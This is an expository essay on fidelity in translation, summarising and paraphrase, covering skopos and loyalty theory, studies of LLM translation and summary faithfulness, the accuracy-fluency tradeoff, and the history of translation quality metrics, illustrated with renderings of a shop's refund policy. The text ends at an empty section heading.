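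Nord also remembers reading about a Swedish youth hostel that asked its German guests not to get up before 6 a.m., its American guests not to come home after 2 a.m. and its Italian guests not to sing after 10 p.m. These requests have almost no content in common, though the director wanted every group to give the other guests a quiet night.

### Two briefs for the refund policy

Suppose the shop needs a version of its refund policy for a new clerk, and writes this brief:

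> This sheet is for a clerk on her first day at the till, who will have nothing else to work from. Tell her what she may refund and when to fetch a manager. If the policy is unclear, give her the safer course.

It also needs a version for an accountant:

> This is for an accountant who is checking the amounts of February's refunds and wants to know how much staff could refund on their own authority. It should report that rule as the policy states it and leave out the rest. A colleague is checking the cards.

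Rendering A is best for the clerk. Following it, she would take every refund over $200 to a manager, which is the safer course, and it keeps the ban on using a different card. C is second best. Because it says "probably", she has to decide about a $350 return by herself, and the invented reason may encourage her to skip the manager when a customer looks honest. B is worst because it omits the ban, which she has no other way to learn about.

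Rendering B serves the accountant best because it gives her the rule she asked for, word for word, and nothing else. C is second best because it makes her read three sentences she doesn't need, and she might copy "to prevent fraud" into her own report as if the shop had given that reason. A is the worst because it could lead her to record every unsigned refund above $200 as a breach of a rule that the shop stated only as probable.

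The clerk needs an instrumental rendering and the accountant a documentary one, so the complete reversal in ranking is not very surprising. B's omissions are the most serious fault under one brief and an advantage under the other. The invented reason in C is a fault under both, since neither brief requires explanations. An auditor should worry that A misreports the policy and still comes first because the brief required caution.

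### Loyalty to author and reader

If purpose outranks fidelity, a client can apparently justify a distorted text just by requesting it in the brief. Koller insisted that translation proper must be judged against the source, whatever its purpose. Newmark thought that emphasizing a text's message sacrificed richness of meaning and the authority of the source. Pym complained of "mercenary experts" who would fight for any purpose if paid. Nord (2007), in *Function plus Loyalty*, agrees that people could easily take the skopos rule to mean that the end justifies the means.

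Nord's remedy is a second principle, loyalty, which she added to the theory in 1989. Loyalty is the translator's responsibility to the people involved, namely the author, the client and the readers, who expect not to be betrayed. She uses "fidelity" for a relation between two texts. Loyalty limits the purposes a translator may accept. A translation can have a different function from its source, but it must not work against what the author was trying to communicate. Her *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions* also requires a translator who departs from what readers expect of a translation to tell them what she is doing and why.

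Nord tried this out on a German New Testament that she published in 1999 with her husband, the biblical scholar Klaus Berger. The Greek word "porneia" covers prostitution, adultery and incest, among other things. Most German Bibles translate it as "Unzucht", an obsolete legal term for punishable sexual practices. Nord thinks this is faithful to the surface of the text but disloyal to Paul, because German readers assume he is condemning things they would never do and so feel no need to change. She and Berger chose a different expression for each context, including "sex scandal" for a man who slept with his mother. Elsewhere they added "new", in square brackets, to "creation" for readers who would not know the idea behind the passage.

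They also preferred to settle ambiguous passages because they believed lay readers could not choose between the interpretations themselves. This is the opposite of exegetical neutrality, and Nord allows it only if the translator discloses and justifies the decision, for example in a footnote.

A loyal version for the clerk might read: "Take every refund over $200 to a manager. (The policy says only that these 'probably' need a sign-off.)" This is as cautious as A and doesn't credit the shop with a rule it never made. Brackets around "to prevent fraud" would show that the shop hadn't written those words, but they wouldn't make the addition a good one, because C's reason is a guess. Nord and Berger could base their additions on biblical scholarship.

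One German reviewer called their modernized wording "completely idiotic". Nord replied that the preface had explained the purpose, so critics could judge only whether the translation achieved it. This is not fully convincing, since a preface does not accompany a verse quoted elsewhere. A note at the top of a chatbot's answer is likewise lost when a colleague forwards a single sentence from it. Disclosure protects readers only if they see it, which is a reason to put it next to the altered passage.

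### What a summary is for

The Cambridge computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, made a similar argument about summaries without drawing on translation theory. She called the general-purpose summary an "ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Even a summary that seems only to reflect its source relies on hidden assumptions, such as that its readers know as much about the subject as the original's readers did. She divided purpose into three factors: the situation in which people will use the summary, its audience, and its use. Readers might use a summary to decide whether to open the source, to refresh their memory of it, or to avoid reading it.

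From this she concluded that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for." She thought comparing a summary with its source was only a rough check, because people cannot easily list the important ideas in a text or agree on whether a summary has captured them. She proposed instead to test directly whether summaries serve their purpose. For example, if a service sends public librarians short summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy, an evaluator could check whether librarians who read the summaries make the same purchases as those who read the full reviews. The test would need many librarians, and prices and other influences could distort the results. If a librarian can't decide, the problem may also be in the review rather than the summary.

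Sparck Jones was right about omissions, as the two refund briefs show. Her argument is less convincing for false statements. If a summary misstates the refund limit as $500, an evaluator can mark the error without asking who will read the summary. She also allowed summaries to include information not in the source, such as background the new readers lack, though a strict test of faithfulness would count that against them. In a 2007 review, also called *Automatic summarising*, she reported that evaluation had improved but still wanted it to take much more account of what summaries are for.

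### Translating with a specification

Language models have made it cheap to try out a brief, because the user can simply type it into the request. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, did this with statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's list. They compared five English versions of each statement. One was the company's own, and one came from Google Translate. ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, produced the other three:

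- a translation from a bare request to translate the text
- a translation from a request with a specification (a detailed brief), which described the document, asked for English that would appeal to international investors and told the model to add no information
- a revision of Google's version under much the same specification, without access to the Japanese

Two bilingual evaluators counted the errors with the specification in front of them. Kayano and Sugawara weighted each style error at 1.5, each error of grammar or other convention at 0.8, and each accuracy error at 0.7. The average scores for the four machine versions follow; lower scores are better.

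| | Google Translate | ChatGPT, bare request | ChatGPT, specification | ChatGPT revising Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 1.82 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Evaluator 2 | 2.29 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

Comparing the two direct ChatGPT translations is the fairest test of the specification, because they differ only in the request. The first evaluator's score fell by a third when the request included the specification, while the second evaluator's hardly changed. Eighteen native English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, also ranked the five versions by overall appeal. They preferred the translation made with the specification to the one made without it, but the effect was small (0.127, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium).

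These readers never saw the Japanese, so their rankings are evidence of appeal, not fidelity. The version that both evaluators scored best came from a model that was not given the Japanese either. Kayano and Sugawara checked all the versions and found no serious errors of meaning, but there were smaller changes. In the statement from All Nippon Airways, Google Translate and the bare request both produced "the possibilities of the sky". With the specification, this became "the limitless potential of the skies", although the request had ruled out additions. Kayano and Sugawara commend the phrase for its positive tone. Their weights penalize an awkward expression more than twice as heavily as an unsupported adjective.

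That may be a sensible weighting for a company that wants to attract investors. An investor who wants to know what the company claims might weight the errors the other way round, and Nord's loyalty extends to her too. An automatic metric that compared each translation with its source, without taking the brief into account, scored Google's literal version highest at 0.830, followed by the translation with the specification at 0.821 and the revision the evaluators liked best at 0.810. On this evidence, stating the purpose made the English somewhat more appealing, but the study does not show that it made the translations more faithful.

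### Three audiences, one score

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, studied AI summaries of 200 clinical trials, 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial once for healthcare providers, once for patients and once for payers, who decide which treatments to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries. Every request described the decision the audience faced, asked for 150 to 200 words and prohibited anything not in the trial record.

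Williams defined faithfulness differently for each audience. Providers need accurate results, side effects and doses, and a description of which patients the trial selected. A summary for patients should weigh risks against benefits, avoid unsupported claims and not play down harms. Payers need the main outcomes, their statistical significance and a fair comparison with other treatments.

But Williams then scored all 1,800 summaries with a single automatic measure. A small language model estimated the probability that the trial record entails each sentence, and Williams averaged the results. Because the measure scores only the sentences that are present, it doesn't penalize a patient's summary for leaving out a serious side effect or a payer's summary for leaving out the main result. It may also score plain language too low, if the model fails to recognize a medical finding in everyday words.

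One annotator graded 51 of the summaries by hand on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average grade of 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. The entailment score correlated weakly with the annotator's overall grades (0.304) and hardly at all with the grades for unsupported claims (−0.058). So it missed the most common fault, which is also the first one listed in Williams's definition for patients. When Williams gave the models published abstracts as background, the average entailment score rose by 0.0125. The rise was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the models made fewer unsupported claims.

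The annotator's grades were broadly similar for all three audiences, though patient summaries did slightly worse on unsupported claims. Williams suggests that plain language requires more paraphrase and inference. With 51 summaries spread over three audiences and three models, a difference that small could easily be chance. The study also can't show whether naming an audience helped, because every request named one.

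The single score was not a fair test for any of the three audiences, because it left out most of what Williams said each of them needed. The six hand-graded aspects are more promising because they include separate grades for main outcomes and safety. An evaluator could hold every summary to the same standard on unsupported claims, then give safety more weight for patients and outcomes more weight for payers.

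## Does fluent wording come at the cost of accuracy?

In Kayano and Sugawara's study, Google's literal translation scored highest when compared with the source, but the evaluators preferred a smoother version. Translators have long suspected that fluency and accuracy conflict. The Chinese translator Yan Fu (Yen Fu in an older spelling) published a Chinese version of Thomas Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* in 1898. In its preface, *General Remarks on Translation*, he named three requirements that are hard to meet: faithfulness, comprehensibility and elegance. Chinese translators still argue about them.

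Yen put comprehensibility first because he thought a faithful translation that nobody can follow is "no translation at all". Western sentences could run to hundreds of words. Chinese that copied their structure would be unreadable, but shortening the sentences might lose ideas, so he absorbed the whole text and then rewrote it. He admitted to reorganizing and elaborating, called the result more an exposition than a translation, and asked later translators not to use his work as an excuse for their own failings.

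Yen used "elegance" to mean the syntax and style of Chinese from before the Han dynasty, already some two thousand years old. Critics found his prose abstruse, though educated readers of his day admired it. Wong (1997) argues in *重釋「信、達、雅」* that all three of Yen's terms served faithfulness, adjusted to readers who knew nothing of the West. If Wong is right, Yen saw no basic conflict between reading well and being accurate, but what reads well depends heavily on the reader.

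The American translator Lawrence Venuti was more suspicious of fluency. In *The Translator's Invisibility*, Venuti (1995) argues that English-language publishers and reviewers accept a translation when it reads as if it were the original. Translators achieve this by keeping to current usage, writing smooth syntax and "fixing a precise meaning". The smoother the translation, the less readers notice that someone chose the words. The reviews Venuti quotes of ten translated works of fiction, from Camus to Bioy Casares, mostly praise or fault the style and seldom consider accuracy. Only one complains of inaccuracy, after calling the prose "wooden".

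Venuti chose these reviews himself, so they work better as illustrations of his point than as evidence for it. He also shows only that fluency hides a translator's choices, and those choices may be good. But "fixing a precise meaning" describes rendering A of the refund policy fairly well, because that rendering changed "probably need" to "must have".

### A theorem about translation systems

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) formalized the suspected conflict between fluency and accuracy in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, extending earlier work on reconstructing data such as images. They define accuracy as closeness to a reference, which can be the source, a trusted human translation or both. Any scoring rule can measure this closeness if it has a best possible score and gives that score to a translation that matches the reference. A system's accuracy is its average score over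 many texts.

Under their definition of naturalness, an evaluator compares everything the system writes across a typical range of sources with a large body of ordinary text in the target language, without checking any output against its source. The system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell the two collections apart, and it becomes less natural as the statistical distance between them grows. The evaluator decides what counts as ordinary text, which might be news for one system and contracts for another.

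Now let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any possible system can reach if its naturalness must be at least N. The theorem has two parts:

1. A(N) never rises as N rises.
2. A(N) is concave, meaning that its graph is straight or bends downward, provided that the distance measure is convex. (Convexity means that a mixture of two systems' output is no further from ordinary text than the average of their two distances.)

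The first part holds because raising N disqualifies some systems and admits no new ones, so the highest accuracy among those that qualify can't rise. For the second part, take the most accurate system at each of two levels of naturalness and toss a coin to decide which one translates each text. The accuracy of this mixture is the average of the two, and by convexity its naturalness is at least the average. The best system at the midpoint must therefore be at least as accurate as the mixture. So each further gain in naturalness lowers the highest achievable accuracy by at least as much as an equal gain before it.

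The first part would hold for almost any pair of goals, and a flat line satisfies it, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that naturalness requires any loss of accuracy. Flamich and colleagues therefore also argue that a perfectly accurate system is perfectly natural only if its output as a whole happens to match the ordinary text. An evaluator could force a match by defining ordinary text as whatever the most accurate system writes. Flamich and colleagues reject this because natural English would then differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese. Without such a definition, they consider an exact match "exceedingly unlikely".

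That seems right, but a slight mismatch might produce only a slight tradeoff. Flamich and colleagues prove a related result for evaluators who use human translations as their ordinary text. If a source can have more than one human translation, no accuracy measure guarantees a match that still holds when the data change slightly.

### Why the theorem doesn't apply to single sentences

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", where "Lehrerin" means a female teacher. The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but leaves out her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

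Still, the second version is correct English, and a writer might use it to distinguish her from a male teacher. It is odd mainly when used routinely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 German sentences mention a teacher and 50 of them use "Lehrerin", while English writers would put "female teacher" in only 2 of 100 such sentences. A system that keeps every detail writes "female teacher" 50 times, and anyone who counted could tell its output from ordinary English. A system that matches the English rate writes it only twice, so it drops the teacher's sex from the other 48 sentences. Between these extremes, each additional "female" preserves one more fact but moves the output further from ordinary English.

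A reader cannot tell from a single sentence which kind of system wrote it, so the theory has no measure of naturalness for one sentence. Many sentences can be translated both accurately and fluently. A translator with more than one sentence to work with can often avoid choosing between accuracy and fluency, for instance by writing "she" in the next sentence.

Flamich and colleagues also looked for the tradeoff in data from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual competition between translation systems. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate each English test sentence into German 1,024 times, then chose the best candidate under different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. Accuracy fell as they gave naturalness more weight. It could not have risen under this method, but it could have stayed the same, so the fall shows that the most accurate candidates were often not the most natural ones.

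The human ratings are better evidence. Among the weaker systems, accuracy and fluency rose together. Among the strongest, the more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. The entry from the company Unbabel came first on the automatic metrics, but human judges preferred other systems. Flamich and colleagues think its developers tuned it to one accuracy metric, which made it less fluent.

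### Simpson's paradox in translation scores

Earlier researchers had often reported the opposite, that accuracy and fluency go together so closely that human raters can hardly separate them. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, argue that both findings are correct. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Here each group consists of the translations of one sentence. One of their examples is "I issued you a refund of the book", with human ratings out of 25:

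| German translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first translation uses "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The third uses the right verb, but in a past tense that Germans typically keep for formal writing.

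Lim and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. For a source x and a translation y:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The left side is the probability of the translation y given the source x. The term p(x | y) on the right stands in for accuracy, because it is hard to guess the source from a translation that has lost information. The term p(y) corresponds to fluency, because unidiomatic text is improbable, and p(x) is fixed for a given source sentence. A competent translator chooses among good candidates, for which p(y | x) is close to its maximum, so the product of accuracy and fluency must be roughly the same for all of them. If one German candidate has twice the p(y) of another, the English source must therefore be only about half as probable given that candidate.

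Across a whole collection, p(x) varies. Short, simple sentences are likely to get translations that score well on both accuracy and fluency, while long, tangled ones are likely to get translations that score badly on both. Pooling all these sentences makes the two scores appear to rise together.

Lim and colleagues tested this on three collections of human and machine translations, using a translation model to estimate the probabilities. Accuracy and fluency were positively correlated across each whole collection, with correlations between 0.625 and 0.685, but negatively correlated among the translations of most individual sources. Human raters had scored two of the collections, and their accuracy and fluency ratings were also negatively correlated for most sources. When the ratings for all sources were pooled, the correlation was 0.392 in one collection and close to zero in the other.

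Bayes' rule may not explain the human ratings, though. Across sources, the size of the conflict between accuracy and fluency in the estimated probabilities was essentially unrelated to its size in the ratings. The argument also assumes that all the candidate translations are good. A careless translation can be both less accurate and less fluent than the others, and it can be corrected without sacrificing either quality.

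### How large is the conflict?

Fluent wording seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in literary translation. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analysed English translations of 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations were by human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small open translation model. To measure fluency, they replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to distinguish translated paragraphs from paragraphs of novels written in English between 1800 and 1930. They counted a translation as more fluent the more it resembled the English novels. They measured faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, a neural network that predicts a translation's quality from the source and the translation alone.

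After adjustment for paragraph length, the overall correlation between the two scores was −0.083, where −1 would mean complete opposition. It was −0.078 for human translators, −0.051 for Google Translate and slightly positive, at 0.013, for TranslateGemma. Even the overall correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

The direction is also open to doubt. Griebel and Underwood suggest that COMET-KIWI may give higher scores to translations that closely follow the source's structure, which would make stiff prose look more faithful than it is. Their fluency score depends on resemblance to old novels, so it may underrate good modern prose. But they pooled different paragraphs, and Lim and colleagues' results suggest that pooling can hide a stronger conflict between fluency and accuracy among versions of the same passage.

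Even a modest conflict between accuracy and fluency can change which system ranks higher. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared pairs of systems in five sets of translations from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, in which human annotators had marked the errors. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, one system was better on adequacy (the field's usual word for accuracy) and the other on fluency. Ranking such a pair by a single score means favoring one quality over the other, and current metrics mostly track adequacy.

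Shayegh and colleagues trace part of this preference to how researchers test the metrics, which is by checking whether a metric ranks systems in the same order as a human score. That score is roughly the sum of penalties for adequacy errors and fluency errors. The competing systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency, so adequacy largely determines the total. On average, ranking by total score agreed with ranking by adequacy for 96% of pairs of systems, and with ranking by fluency for 76%. A metric that doesn't penalize awkward wording can therefore do well in such a test.

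Some of the imbalance comes from annotators, who may think errors of meaning are worse, and some from the choice of systems. When Shayegh and colleagues constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, agreement with the total rose to 82% for fluency and fell to 62% for adequacy. An auditor concerned with fidelity may be content with metrics that favour adequacy, but a different set of systems could have favoured another metric. Flamich and colleagues and Lim and colleagues prefer to report adequacy and fluency separately, as translation researchers did for decades.

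### Do readers trust fluent mistakes?

Readers who can't check the source can judge a translation by little except its fluency. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed five machine-translated news passages to 89 people in the United States. For the fourth, one group saw a good translation, another a clumsy one, and a third a fluent but misleading one. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, then read a human translation and could revise their rating.

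Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage, but recovered after the next good one. After the misleading passage, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. Participants trusted the misleading passage no less after reading the human translation that contradicted it (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

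This was a small pilot with one example of each kind of error. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers got a simple question about it wrong, so they may have been reacting to confusion as much as to style. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether readers of the misleading passage noticed the contradiction.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that measured what people did as well as what they felt. In it, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington tried to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and for each message chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors. In one message she says that she stepped on letters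 and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in writing, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every kind. The 353 with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings, even with the Spanish text in front of them. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice either problem, although English speakers had spotted the awkward sentences when the researchers checked their materials. A modest effect would be easy to miss in a group this small. Visitors without good Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, and they were no less confident when they did.

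The researchers told visitors after each choice whether it was right, so those who had been misled could find out. The misled visitors rated their willingness to use the tool again at 2.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.00 for those who had seen wrong but harmless translations and 2.81 for those who had seen awkward but harmless ones. Awkward wording therefore put people off the tool at least as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place. The differences are small and visitors had nothing real at stake, but a developer who relied on user satisfaction would have more reason to fix the style than the meaning.

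Someone who reads an AI summary without opening the source is in much the same position as a visitor who doesn't know Spanish. Having both texts in English helps only if the reader compares them.

### Paraphrase within one language

Flamich and colleagues wrote about translation between languages, so applying their theorem to paraphrase is an inference. The proof carries over, since neither part requires the source and the rendering to be in different languages. But the argument that accuracy and naturalness conflict in practice is much weaker for paraphrase. A system that returns every English text unchanged is perfectly accurate, and its output is exactly as natural as the sources. If those sources are ordinary English, the output matches natural English and the system sacrifices neither. Flamich and colleagues excluded such a match because natural English should not depend on another language,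 a reason that doesn't apply when the source is also English. They also expect only a mild tradeoff between languages that correspond closely, such as Spanish and Catalan, so it should usually be milder still within one language.

A paraphrase has to change some of the wording, but it can usually keep the words that matter most. Fluency is likely to reduce accuracy again when a request sets a style that differs from the source's. Suppose that thousands of shops ask a model to make their draft policies sound professional, and that the drafts express doubt more often than professional policies normally do. To match the usual style, the model would have to remove some of those expressions of doubt, much as the translation system had to drop "female". Rendering A shows what one such removal would look like. Experiments would be needed to show whether AI editing really shifts style in this way.

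Even then, the pressure applies to the model's output as a whole. "Larger refunds probably need a manager's sign-off" is already fluent, so an editor can't use the theorem to justify changing "probably need" to "must have."

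## How has the fidelity of translations been measured?

To study the conflict between accuracy and fluency, researchers need a way to score accuracy. Methods for doing this go back to the 1950s, when researchers first wanted to know how well a computer could translate. These methods do not all measure the same kind of fidelity.

### Ratings, shared words and questions

In *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) wanted to measure how well a translation preserves the exact meaning of the original. Meaning had no accepted definition, so they tried several more modest procedures.

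The most direct method was to ask people who knew both languages to rate translations from 0 to 100. The texts were four summaries from an acoustics journal, two in French and two in German. To imitate a machine, the researchers looked up every word separately, and editors who never saw the original then worked from the lists of English equivalents. When the editors only picked the best word from each list, the translations from French averaged 35.2. When they rewrote the result as proper English, the average rose to 68.3, although they knew no more about the original. One editor wrote that in a stratified atmosphere "one must always think of the echoes", because the French verb for "reflect" can also mean "think". A second group of judges, who never saw the originals, gave much the same ratings as the first. The judges seem to have been rating grammar at least as much as fidelity.

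A second procedure counted shared words. If the standard translation is "The house is on the right" and a student writes "The house leans to the right", the student has four of the six words and scores 0.67. With the refund policy as the standard, rendering A scores 25/27, or 0.93, and B scores 0.30. C scores a perfect 1.00 because the procedure doesn't penalize extra words.

The third came from Claude Shannon's information theory. One person guesses a translation x letter by letter with no help, and another guesses it with a second translation, y, in view. The number of wrong guesses gives an estimate of the information in each case, and the difference is what the two translations share:

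T = H(x) − H_y(x)

Here H(x) is the information in x, and H_y(x) is the information left in x for someone who already has y. Two good translations of a sentence shared about 0.8 bits of information per letter, while a good one and a poor one shared 0.05. Miller and Beebe-Center found the method too laborious to pursue. The method would also underrate a good paraphrase that used unexpected words, because people have to guess the spelling as well as the sense.

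Finally, they proposed asking people who had read only the translation questions about the original. An intelligent reader should be able to answer all the questions with a good translation and none without any translation. They wrote six sample questions but never tested them. This method comes closest to measuring whether a translation serves its purpose, and researchers have since built metrics for summaries on the same idea. It would catch the faults in B, whose readers could not say when the refund rules end, and in A, whose readers would wrongly say that a $350 refund definitely needs a sign-off. But C would pass, because only the question "Why do larger refunds need a sign-off?" would expose its invented reason, and nobody writing questions from the source would think to ask that.

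### How much does the original still tell the reader?

Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, separated the two qualities that the earlier judges had apparently mixed together. He ran his experiment for ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that was assessing machine translation. Raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility, from 1 to 9, without seeing the original. Then they read the original and scored how informative it was, given what they had already understood. If the translation was faithful, the original should have nothing left to tell them, so a low score is good. The main points on this second scale were:

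- 9: the original completely changes or reverses the meaning.
- 6: it adds considerable information and puts the reader on the right track.
- 3: it corrects one or two possibly critical words, which gives the meaning a slightly different twist.
- 1: it adds nothing.
- 0: it contains less than the translation, because the translator has added something, apparently to help the reader.

Carroll used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines. He drew 144 sentences at random and presented them out of context. No rater saw the same sentence in two translations. Eighteen of the 36 raters could read Russian. The rest were Harvard science students who didn't read Russian, so they compared each sentence with a careful English translation made for the study.

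Carroll reported to the committee that the students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. The students agreed with one another more closely than the readers of Russian did, and both groups agreed more closely on intelligibility than on informativeness. Averaged over whole translations, intelligibility and informativeness scores had an almost perfect negative correlation, meaning that the original added less when the translation was clearer. Carroll concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would be adequate for most practical purposes, though he advised collecting both in case a particular translator was unfaithful.

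That conclusion relied on six translations that varied widely in quality. If all the translations are fluent, as those of current language models usually are, intelligibility hardly varies and can't be used to measure fidelity. Carroll's own data include an intelligible sentence that mistranslates the original. Students rated the published human translation's "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" 8.33 for intelligibility, but the original says that by no means can every machine be called an automaton. After seeing the original, they rated it 5.67 for informativeness.

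The table gives plausible informativeness scores for the refund policy, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence of the policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign-off for larger refunds | 3 | left out | 0 |
| Ban on a different card | 1 | left out | 1 |
| End date | 1 | left out | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.50** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

By this measure C is the most faithful and A the least. B does well because Carroll discarded any sentence that a translator had wholly or partly left out. He considered such carelessness a matter for managers. A rater who read all of B and then the whole policy would probably choose 7 or 8. C does best because of the zero, which Carroll added to the scale for information that translators had justifiably supplied from the context. He held that unjustified additions make a translation less faithful, but he gave raters no number for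 them, so C gets a better average than an exact copy of the policy would.

Rating whole texts and recording additions separately would easily repair both faults. Having raters read the source second is worth keeping, because a rater who has already read "must have" as a firm rule will notice when the source has "probably" instead.

### House's profiles and the interpreter's duty

Translation scholars were meanwhile looking for alternatives to numerical scores. In *A Model for Translation Quality Assessment* (1977), the German scholar Juliane House asked the assessor to work out how a source text functions before judging its translation. The assessor describes the source's subject, the relationship between writer and reader, and the medium, then describes the translation in the same way and lists the mismatches. The assessor lists changes in factual meaning and breaches of the target language's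 rules separately, and ends with a written judgement.

Like Nord, House distinguished translations that work as new texts, such as a tourist leaflet, from those that remain visibly addressed to somebody else, such as a wartime speech. Her approach is slow and depends on the assessor's skill, but it covers changes that the numerical methods miss, such as C's change from a direct command to a rule about staff.

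Court interpreters in the US federal courts work under stricter professional standards, which require them to alter, omit or add nothing and to keep the speaker's level of language. For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded Spanish interpreters at work in American courts. She found that they often changed how politely or hesitantly a witness spoke, even when they kept the facts. In her experiments, mock jurors found a witness more convincing and trustworthy when the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address instead of dropping them. In *Interpreters' Treatment of Discourse Markers in Courtroom Questions* (1999), Sandra Hale found that interpreters in Australia often left out words such as "well" and "now", which lawyers use to challenge a witness. Jerome's critics had complained about a similar omission. These studies support requiring a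 rendering to keep words such as "probably", since listeners judge a speaker partly by them.

### From scales to marked errors

Machine translation researchers kept using rating scales. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) outlines the history. In 1994, a US government programme scored adequacy, fluency and comprehension. The annual WMT competition began in 2006 with five-point scales for adequacy and fluency, then switched to ranking translations against each other, and from 2017 used a single continuous score that focused on adequacy. WMT dropped fluency partly because its ratings were found to correlate highly with those for adequacy.

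Raters using an adequacy scale judge roughly how much of the meaning survives. B would score badly, but the scale doesn't prompt raters to look for additions like C's. A single score also doesn't show what the rater objected to.

Freitag and colleagues therefore had professional translators mark individual errors in entries from the 2020 competition, and the rankings changed considerably. One of the ten English-to-German entries was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. The competition's raters had ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who have to point to an error are less likely to penalize a translation merely for not being literal, which is an important safeguard when judging paraphrases.

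Their method was a version of MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a framework developed in European research projects between 2012 and 2018. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists its seven categories of error: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Accuracy errors include mistranslations, omissions and additions. The annotator also rates the severity of each error. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weights as 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Users can multiply these by a further weight for categories that matter more to them.

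W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web standards organization, defines the final score in terms of a "normed" penalty, meaning one adjusted for length. In the simplest version this is the penalty per word:

quality score = 100 × (1 − total penalty ÷ number of words)

In rendering A, the annotator would mark "must have" as a mistranslation. If the error is major and the category has no extra weight, the penalty is 5. The policy has 27 words, so the score is 100 × (1 − 5/27), or 81.5. The same calculation for all three renderings, counting every error as major, gives:

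| Rendering | Errors | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one mistranslation | 5 | 81.5 |
| B | three omissions | 15 | 44.4 |
| C | one addition | 5 | 81.5 |

C now loses points for its invented reason. But the scores depend heavily on how severe the annotator judges each error to be. If the annotator thought A's error minor, A's score would rise to 96.3, and if critical, it would fall to 63.0. The scores also depend on the brief. The accountant had asked for the other three sentences to be left out, so for her B contains no errors and scores 100.

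Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. That makes sense for a competition, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. Someone also has to choose a pass mark. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* reports that the American Translators Association fails any candidate with more than 18 error points in its certification exam.

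Error marking also showed that human translators working from English into German made fewer errors than the machine translation systems of 2020 in almost every category. But the humans lost more points for additions, 0.067 per segment against 0.025 for the machines. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the translators added words to make the German read well.

### What learned metrics predict

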